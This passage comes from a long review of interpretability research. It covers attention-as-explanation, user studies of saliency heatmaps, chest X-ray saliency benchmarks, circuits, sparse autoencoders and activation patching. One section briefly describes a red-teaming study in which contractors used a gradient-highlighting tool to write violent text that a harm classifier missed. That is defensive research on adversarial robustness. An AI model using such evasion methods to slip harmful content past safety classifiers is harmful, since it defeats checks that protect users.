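Finally, they gave various attention weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation, and measured its F1 score:

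| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's attention weights helped the simple model most on three of the four tasks, and the deliberately different weights usually made it worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that normal attention contains information about which words matter.

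Attention does carry information, but mostly about which words matter for the task. The last row of the table can also support the other side, because it comes from a network that classified the reviews just as well while its attention pointed to unhelpful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such networks are a reason for caution when looking to attention for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. But they argue that alternatives are no objection if an explanation only has to be plausible. Here the two papers disagree more about what "explanation" means than about the facts.

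*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words would use attention when other methods are designed to produce them. This is the best practical argument against using attention this way, although those other methods have the problems described in earlier sections and also disagree with one another.

By 2022 the usual position was to be cautious about treating attention as an explanation. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports both sides and urges researchers to be extremely careful, but says attention can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agrees with other importance scores, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention fails as an explanation.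 They measured trust and reliance, so their result concerns usefulness and doesn't establish whether attention is faithful to the model.

The dispute over whether attention weights show importance remains unresolved. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) calls this reading of them "abstract and ill-defined", and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicts that the debate will not be settled soon. The original experiments also provide little evidence about today's models, because both teams drew their conclusions from LSTMs, and raw attention is even harder to interpret in transformers. Newer methods that combine attention with gradients or relevance scores need the same tests as other attribution methods.

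## Whether the explanations helped people

A method can do well on automatic tests without helping the people who read its heatmaps. To test whether explanations help, researchers gave people a task, such as spotting a classifier's mistakes or predicting its next answer, and measured how well they did. The results depended heavily on the task and on what the participants already knew.

### Judging whether a classifier is right

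In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning experts. Each participant saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, then decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw an attribution, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation. A fourth group saw a salient-object map, in which a separate network highlights the main object in the picture without using the classifier. The fifth group saw the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the photograph in the classifier's internal representation.

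The team had also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The lay participants' average accuracy was as follows:

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
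| Confidence and salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, and people who saw the nearest images did better than those who saw Grad-CAM or the salient-object map. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbations or the nearest images did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence.

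These figures come from an unusual mix of images. The network had labelled a third of them correctly and a third incorrectly, and the team had altered the rest very slightly so that it would mislabel them. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on the dog images.

For a more realistic estimate, Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and heatmaps helped by up to four percentage points, with the best group reaching 88.8%. But all three kinds of heatmap, including the salient-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, beat the simple rule by about six to eight points. Much of the benefit may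 therefore have come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from explaining the decision.

On ordinary dog photographs, the simple rule was right 81.1% of the time. Only people who saw the nearest images did better, at 82.9%. People who saw the confidence alone or with any heatmap did worse than the rule.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to prior knowledge. About half of the ImageNet classes are man-made things, many of them familiar, so people can often judge the label for themselves. Few people know 120 dog breeds, and a heatmap over a dog's body does not show them which detail separates one breed from another. Nearest images can supply this knowledge. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the three real lorikeets shown had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. But nearest images misled people on altered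 dog photographs, where the wrong label was often a very similar breed and the examples made it look right. This is why they did badly on dogs in the table, although they did best on ordinary dog photographs.

The experts also did better with examples than with heatmaps. Six who saw the nearest images averaged 76.7% on ImageNet, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. The groups were too small for a precise estimate of the gap, but there is no sign that familiarity with attribution methods made the heatmaps more useful.

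### Choosing without class names

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than prior knowledge. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, on bird species and ImageNet.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. The heatmaps were therefore little help in spotting errors. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. However, nobody did the task without explanations, so the study cannot establish that they caused the trust. People may accept most predictions anyway.

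The main task showed participants explanations for four possible classes and asked which class was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The maps helped least when the network was wrong, which limits their use for catching mistakes.

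Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can fail to show people what a network predicted if the differences that decide the prediction are too small to see. BagNet, a network designed to be readable, adds up the evidence for each class from small patches and displays that evidence in a heatmap, so the map is faithful by design. To find out what the network predicted, participants only had to choose the map with the most red. On birds, they did so 50.4% of the time when the prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the maps for the leading classes looked too similar to tell apart.

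Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. People may give up accuracy for explanations that do not help them find errors. In the 200-person blinded study described earlier, explanations did make people more doubtful of a flawed model, but not enough to reject it.

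*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers, and for hiding some of the numbers the models use. These objections mainly concern two other models in the study, which compare parts of a photograph with stored examples. They apply less to the Grad-CAM results, which come from people choosing answers to questions with a correct answer.

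### Learning to predict the model

An explanation might be more useful for learning how a model behaves in general than for checking one prediction. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, an attribution for each. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without explanations.

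Hiding the explanations during the test matters because a heatmap with the word "wolf" written across it would let anyone predict the answer without teaching them anything about the model. The experiment also used a different group of people for each method, so practice with one method could not improve the score of another.

If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for a new image, the usefulness of a method after *K* training images is

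usefulness = P(people trained with explanations predict *f*(*x*)) / P(people trained without them predict *f*(*x*))

The overall score is the average accuracy over the three tests of people trained with explanations, divided by that of people trained without them. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. On photographs of huskies and wolves, for example, people trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the model's answers, an average of 82.5%. People trained without explanations averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's score is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34.

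The control group saw heatmaps from an algorithm that marks eye-catching parts of a picture without using the model. In the table, bold marks the attribution methods that were significantly better than no explanation:

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
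| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky and wolf result is this experiment's best evidence that attribution can help people. The model relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass, and half of its answers were wrong, so being able to tell a husky from a wolf was no advantage. The experiment confirms the original LIME demonstration, adding the separate groups of people and the control map that it lacked. The control map did not help, so the benefit came from information about the model and not just from looking at a heatmap.

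The leaves belonged to two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape, so the explanations had to direct people to details such as veins and edges. Plain gradients did best, along with SmoothGrad, although they had been among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves. Pixel-level maps may suit small details better than Grad-CAM's smooth blobs, but one dataset is not enough to establish this.

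For ImageNet, Colin and colleagues chose two classes that the network often confused, kit foxes and red foxes. None of the explanation methods helped people. The paper describes this as a failure on ImageNet, but that description is too broad because the study tested one unusually difficult pair out of a thousand classes. The result is compatible with the gains that Nguyen and colleagues measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where people could often recognise the object themselves.

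Colin and colleagues' explanation is that attribution shows where the important features are but not what they are. A heatmap may highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. This hardly matters for the husky and the wolf, because people can easily see that the highlighted region contains snow.

To test the idea, the team used a measure of how similar two images look to people to compare the regions that each method highlighted in the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the attributions were, and the foxes' regions were very similar. The explanation is plausible and also fits the dog breeds. But the correlation rests on only three datasets, which also differ in the network, its prediction accuracy and how familiar people are with the subject. A stronger test would keep the network and task fixed and vary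 only how alike the classes look.

### Automatic scores and human benefit

Researchers usually choose attribution methods by automatic scores because experiments with people are slow. These studies found little sign that better scores lead to more useful explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues used three scores that compare a heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the object. The simplest, the pointing game, checks whether the heatmap's highest-scoring point lies inside the box. The correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbations on either dataset. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between Grad-CAM's results on such scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

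This is unsurprising for scores based on object boxes, because a map that covers a whole dog scores well but doesn't show someone choosing between two breeds which part of the dog matters. These scores also don't measure faithfulness.

Colin and colleagues instead measured faithfulness, using the deletion test. Across methods and datasets, better deletion scores did not predict greater usefulness, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. Some of the methods that helped people least on the husky and leaf datasets had among the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

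A simpler reading is that deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness. Its rankings can change with the colour of the replacement pixels, as they did in the breast MRI study. The result is therefore strong evidence against using deletion scores to choose explanations for people, but weak evidence that faithfulness itself does harm. People could hardly have learned to predict the husky classifier so well from an unfaithful map.

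The team also tested whether simpler maps help more, measuring complexity by the size of the compressed image file. On huskies and wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful, but the results for leaves were unclear. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity does not explain why they failed.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper, argues that post-hoc tools have had limited impact on developers, experts and decision-makers despite years of research. It says researchers should define what an explanation is and what properties it must have before inventing more methods. Clear definitions would help people choose a suitable test, but the BagNet result suggests they are not enough, because people could not read that network's prediction from its heatmaps even though the heatmaps have a precise meaning.

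### Finding a text classifier's errors

Attribution has helped people more with text and tables. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it helped people judge the sentiment of film reviews, detect fake reviews, and predict from medical data which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. It helped little with estimating house prices, and sometimes made people's estimates worse. In one of the text studies, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. When the model is usually right, this can produce a gain in average accuracy without helping people notice its mistakes.

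A more demanding use of explanations is to search for a model's mistakes. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then paid contractors to write violent continuations that it would miss. Some contractors had a tool that used gradients to find the words with the most influence on the classifier's score, highlighted them, and suggested replacements.

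Contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find each error with the tool and 20 minutes without it. The team then retrained the classifier on the errors to make it more robust. After that, finding a new error took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it, so the tool saved about 35% of the time before retraining and about 41% after.

The outcome here is objective because the classifier either misses the violent text or does not. The study does not separate the effect of the highlights from that of the suggested replacements, which may have saved much of the time on their own. But the task suits attribution well. A contractor can change a highlighted word and immediately check the new score, so a misleading highlight wastes only a few seconds, whereas a doctor looking at a heatmap usually has no such check.

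### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

A wrong explanation could do the most harm in medicine, but many of the medical studies tested only whether the heatmaps highlighted the disease and did not test the people using them.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a medical device. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. A separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines, which gave a human standard to compare the heatmaps with. The team used two measures:

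overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

hit rate = share of X-rays where the map's highest point lies inside the reference outline

Scoring heatmaps by overlap and by hits can give very different results. On one X-ray with fluid around the lung, a heatmap had an overlap of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' in the preprint (24.0% in the published article), and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap in overlap was widest for small lung lesions, at 76.2%. But for consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), Grad-CAM's overlap was 56.1% better. Radiologists often disagree about the edges of such areas, so their own overlap with the reference was far from perfect.

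Grad-CAM's low resolution probably explains part of the gap, since each cell of its grid is more than 140 pixels across on an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. The maps did worse on small, long or irregular findings. High accuracy at detecting a finding did not guarantee a good map. The networks recognised medical devices with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the highest point on the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

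A heatmap may match the radiologists poorly for at least two reasons. The network may have relied on something other than the disease, and the heatmap correctly shows this, or the network may have used the disease and the heatmap is wrong. Saporta and colleagues call the second case the "nightmare scenario" because a hospital might reject a good model because of a bad map. They acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish the two cases. It shows that the maps are unreliable for locating disease, but not how faithfully they reflect what the network used.

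Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, added a revealing comparison. They tested eight methods on X-rays of collapsed lungs and of pneumonia. They also averaged the experts' outlines over all the earlier patients and used this one average map for every new patient. The scores below measure how well a map ranks diseased pixels above the others, where 1 is perfect:

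| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of pixels, was the only one of the eight methods that located disease significantly better than the average map, which doesn't depend on the patient's X-ray.

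The team also randomised the network's weights and checked whether each method's map changed at least as much as it would for a different patient. Only Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and their combination passed on both datasets. XRAI failed on both, although it was the best at locating disease.

Finally, the team trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' maps using SSIM. XRAI did best again, with 0.836 on pneumonia, while SmoothGrad scored 0.270. These scores are hard to interpret, although Arun and colleagues treat repeatability as desirable. A map that barely depends on the weights will look similar for two networks, so XRAI's high score may come from the same fault that made it fail the randomisation test. Also, faithful maps should differ if the two networks rely on different features.

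The advice to use a network trained to locate disease when the goal is to find it is sound, but that network would not show what the original classifier relied on.

### Explanations in the clinic

Doctors' opinions are a poor guide to which saliency maps work. Arun and colleagues point out that eye specialists in one study rated Guided Backpropagation highly, although it does badly on several tests of faithfulness. They also cite a study in which clinicians did no better with saliency maps and the model's prediction than with the prediction alone.

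*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. In a passage quoted by Communications of the ACM, it describes a clinician looking at a heatmap of a chest X-ray. The clinician cannot tell from the map whether the network used a cloudy patch in the lung, the shape of the heart's border, or a texture produced by the scanner and unrelated to the disease. Clinicians tend to assume that the network used whichever feature they would have considered important. Colin and colleagues found the same problem with the foxes, but here the clinician may not notice that the map lacks this information.

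Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thoroughly testing a model's accuracy, both where its developers built it and elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

A randomised study later supported their doubts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference between these two drops could be due to chance. The explanations therefore did not reliably protect clinicians from a bad model, when they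 would be most valuable.

Accuracy tests can also miss problems. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat them. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, the network could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need it most. A good heatmap might expose this, because a drain is easy to recognise. Developers who study many heatmaps before a model is used on patients can then run further tests, but a doctor with one patient and one heatmap usually can't.

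Hospitals may also be able to use models that need no separate explanation. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray classifier designed to explain its predictions through patches of the image. Over the ten findings that Saporta and colleagues used, its average AUROC was 0.907, against 0.908 for a standard network. A design like this removes the doubt about whether the map matches the model, with almost no loss of accuracy, but clinicians still can't tell from a highlighted patch which feature inside it mattered.

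## Why researchers turned to the inside of the network

User studies suggested that heatmaps show which part of an image mattered but not what the network detected there. Before those studies, a few researchers had already stopped scoring pixels and begun to examine what a network's internal units detect and how they connect. Their work, which became known as mechanistic interpretability, was only partly a response to the failures of attribution.

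### Objections to scoring the input

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) argued in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that single pixels may be the wrong thing to score. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, changes with brightness and contrast, and is far removed from a concept such as "Labrador retriever". They preferred to ask whether a feature the network had detected at some position, such as a floppy ear, mattered.

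A heatmap can't show what each detector contributed, even if it is computed at a hidden layer, because it adds up the contributions of all the detectors at each position. Suppose that in one spot a floppy-ear detector adds 3 to the Labrador logit and a grass detector subtracts 2. The map shows 1 there, the same as in a spot where a single fur detector adds 1. The team still used attribution, but they multiplied each detector's activation by its gradient, which is gradient times input applied at a hidden layer.

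Stephen Casper, who led the sticker tests, objected in 2023 that an attribution covers only the input it explains. It may show that a network used the sticker in one photograph, but not how the network would treat kinds of images nobody has tried. Casper also argued that people could learn as much by running the model on test images and looking for patterns in its outputs. This is plausible, but Casper knew of no study that had compared the two methods.

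*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, adds that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them and cannot directly establish causes. The survey focuses on internal methods because they suit goals that input attribution was never claimed to serve, such as editing a network by hand, reverse engineering its solution, or detecting hidden knowledge that could contribute to deception, but it does not dismiss attribution.

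Some attribution methods, by design, cannot show a network's intermediate steps. Integrated Gradients, for example, always gives the same scores to two networks with the same outputs, even if they compute those outputs differently.

### Circuits in an image network

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study cells. The team, based at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. They treat a direction as the basic unit of a network. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and often a single neuron. They call these directions "features", although they are not parts of the input like pixels or words. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

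One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its weights show that it responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. A heatmap of a car might highlight the same windows and wheels, but it would not show that their arrangement matters. Researchers can also use the weights to predict how the neuron will respond to other pictures. For instance, a car lying on its roof should activate it less.

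The most careful evidence concerns neurons that detect curves. Researchers generated images that strongly activated these neurons, and the images contained curves. They also checked which ImageNet photographs activated the neurons and tested them with artificial curves. When they rotated the photographs, one neuron's activation fell as that of the neuron for the next angle rose. Finally, they set the weights by hand according to their explanation, a stricter test than most heatmaps are given, and the rebuilt detectors behaved much like the originals.

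Olah and colleagues call their general claims speculative. They could not rule out that something else occasionally activates the curve detectors, and they did not understand many of the smaller weights. Their evidence that the same circuits form in different networks was anecdotal. But a claim about a circuit is easy to test, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Such a claim, however, covers only a tiny part of what the network does.

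### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons do not have one clear meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent 25 different relationships.

Olah and colleagues found a possible reason in the layer after the car detector. There, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate neuron for cars. They call this superposition and suggest it lets a network represent more things than it has neurons, as long as those things rarely appear together.

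A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three things: "car" as (1, 0), "dog" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "boat" as (−0.5, −0.87). To read one of them, the next layer multiplies the stored numbers by that thing's direction, adds up the products and sets negative results to zero:

| In the picture | Stored numbers | Car reading | Dog reading | Boat reading |
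|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and dog | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer stores a car, a dog or a boat perfectly when only one appears, weakens any two that appear together, and loses all three when they appear together. Someone who looked only at the first number would see it change for all three.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a second network that rewrites the activations *h* as a sum of directions d_i with strengths s_i. Training minimises

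|*h* − Σ_i s_i d_i|² + λ Σ_i s_i, with every s_i ≥ 0

The first term keeps the sum close to the original activations, and the second keeps most strengths at or near zero. A successful autoencoder would represent the stored numbers (−0.5, 0.87) with one active direction, "dog". Researchers then interpret each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Sparse autoencoders came later than the original circuits work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that promising results from the AI company Anthropic in 2023 set off the flood of papers on them. They point out that the method assumes that directions combine linearly, and that researchers still need resource-intensive experiments to check whether the network uses what the autoencoder finds.

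### Copying activations between runs

The usual experiment for this is activation patching, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on one input and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second input, but replace one internal value with the saved value from the first run.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards the answer for the first input.

Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with one the network produced for another input. If the output changes a lot, the replaced value carried information that mattered for the answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues. It follows the same logic as occlusion, but uses a value from a normal input instead of a grey square. This reduces the out-of-distribution problem but does not remove it, because the patched run mixes activations that may never otherwise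 occur together.

In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where language models store facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The states that mattered most included some in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The team then changed weights in those layers to make the model give a different answer. Word scores for the same sentence would probably highlight "Space Needle", which a reader could guess without them.

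### Two explanations of one sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a much larger circuit. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object.

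Across 100,000 such sentences built from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The two logits differed by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy on this task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name is more likely than every other word.

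Suppose a user explains the difference between the two logits by occlusion, and replaces the second "John" with "Bob". The model now has no good reason to prefer Mary to John, so the second "John" should get a large positive score for "Mary". That is a useful and slightly surprising result. But at least three rules would produce it:

- choose the name that appears only once;
- avoid the most recent name;
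- avoid the person who is doing the giving.

The user could separate these rules by trying other sentences, without looking inside the model, but would first have to think of them. Wang and colleagues instead found heads that carry out the first rule:

1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and pass on the information that this name has appeared before, and where.
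2. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads use this information to steer the next group of heads away from both occurrences of "John".
3. Name Mover Heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The team worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes an attention head's effect only along chosen routes. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching three late heads sharply lowered the model's preference for the correct name, and these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on that name.

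The main weakness of attention maps is that they show where a head attends but not what it passes on. To test what the three heads pass on, the team fed other names through their weights. For each head, the same name came out among the top five words in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Unlike the word scores, the circuit also implies that the model should become less certain if another sentence in the middle mentions Mary again, because neither name would then appear only once.

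The explanation has large gaps, however, and some resemble the problems of attribution. When the team disabled the Name Mover Heads, other heads that had been inactive took over the copying. Removing one component at a time can therefore hide redundancy, as it did with the dog's two eyes. The team also had to choose a baseline. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so they used its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which some of the heads detect.

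The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, though the paper gives its size as 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. Two of these heads consistently make the right answer less likely, perhaps to limit the penalty for mistakes. The team did not study the layers between the attention steps, although the model could not do the task when they disabled all but the first of these layers. The circuit also failed the team's hardest test of whether it included everything the model used.

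The circuit account better explains how GPT-2 small chooses the name. But it took a research team a great deal of work to explain one sentence pattern in a small model, while word scores can be computed in seconds for any sentence.

### How far the critiques caused the move

Chris Olah, who started OpenAI's interpretability team, gives the most direct account. In posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain who was so put off by saliency maps that he declared "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" partly to convince such sceptics that circuits were different. Distrust of saliency maps therefore shaped the name and how Olah presented the work, but it is less clear that it led to the work itself, which built on earlier research into visualising neurons.

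*Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, a late-2021 post by a medical imaging researcher, describes a more direct effect. Its author surveyed the literature in early 2020, found papers that exposed major problems with heatmaps, including Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, and lost confidence in the methods. The author first proposed models that explain themselves and discovered the circuits work only later. They also note that academics had done little to follow up on that work, and guess that circuits were too slow and difficult to study. Any shift the critiques caused toward studying the inside of the network was still small in 2021.

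The criticisms of attribution published in 2021 and 2022 also came too late to have started the research programme on network internals, though they may have encouraged later researchers. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. The main user studies appeared in 2021, the work on disagreement between explanation methods and on unknown spurious signals in 2022, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem in December 2022.

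Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that attribution and the study of network internals arose at about the same time. Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper supports this, since it introduced occlusion, an attribution method, and also showed what internal units respond to. Davies and Khakzar say attribution attracted more attention because most networks were classifiers, so researchers naturally asked why a network had chosen a particular label. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data before anyone chooses a task for them, shifted the question to what a model has learned. Davies and Khakzar regard the two approaches as complementary.

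This explains the later growth better than the beginning, because the first circuits were found in an ordinary image classifier. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe much of what happened next. The circuits researchers moved from images to language in 2021, but language researchers had been studying internal representations, attention and individual neurons for years. They had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods, so they had no dominant heatmap practice to abandon. Many newcomers came from outside the field, drawn by arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity and that understanding it might reduce the danger. Grants for such work also helped attract people.

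Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that the inside of a neural network could not be understood. He credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to show otherwise, though he admits that having worked with these researchers colours his account. Early successes such as the curve detectors gave people a reason to look inside networks whether or not heatmaps worked.

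Critiques of attribution methods were one of several reasons researchers turned to the inside of the network. They mattered most to a small group working on images from about 2018 to 2020. Language models and concern about AI safety probably contributed more to the growth of this research after that.

### What researchers publish and what people use

Research on attribution continued as work on internals grew. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a position paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML, analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. It gives their dates as 2023–2024, although its detailed results also include ICLR 2025. On average, 18% of the papers were mainly about attribution, 19% about mechanistic interpretability and 31% about concept-based explanations, which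 include sparse autoencoders. A paper could count in more than one group.

The averages hide differences between the conferences:

| Conference | Attribution | Mechanistic | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 18.4% | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 11.1% | 23.4% | 32.5% |
| ICML 2023 | 23.7% | 7.9% | 34.2% |
| ICML 2024 | 24.7% | 17.3% | 25.9% |
| ICLR 2024 | 15.2% | 19.6% | 28.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | 15.3% | 30.1% | 33.7% |

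The share of mechanistic papers rose at all three conferences, but the share of attribution papers fell at only one. This looks more like a new field growing beside an old one than like researchers leaving attribution.

The team also checked two specialised conferences from 2025. At CVPR, the computer vision conference, 23% of the explainability papers concerned attribution and 8% concerned mechanistic work. At ACL, the language conference, 9% concerned attribution and 27% mechanistic work. The samples are small, but the pattern fits the view that language models led researchers to study the inside of the network. If the critiques had been the main cause, computer vision should have shifted to mechanistic work first, because most of the critiques were aimed at that field.

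A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers. The team checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checked, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 70% and 96%, so the one-point gap between attribution and mechanistic work is too small to interpret. The larger differences are more believable, but they depend on the papers' own descriptions of their work.

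Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Twenty-four (70.6%) had used attribution, and only four (11.8%) had used mechanistic methods. Even a random sample of this size would only narrow the share using attribution to between roughly 54% and 83%. This sample was not random, and about 70% of participants were academics, so it is a poor guide to industry.

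The gap between 24 and four is still large, and the participants' reasons for choosing their methods help to explain it. About half chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly as many because it was popular. Only 29% gave rigorous research as a reason. Attribution has had standard software for years, so people can keep using it whatever the latest papers are about. Most participants said their explanations had helped at least moderately, but 15 of the 34 did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

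## Attribution applied to internal components, and how it fares

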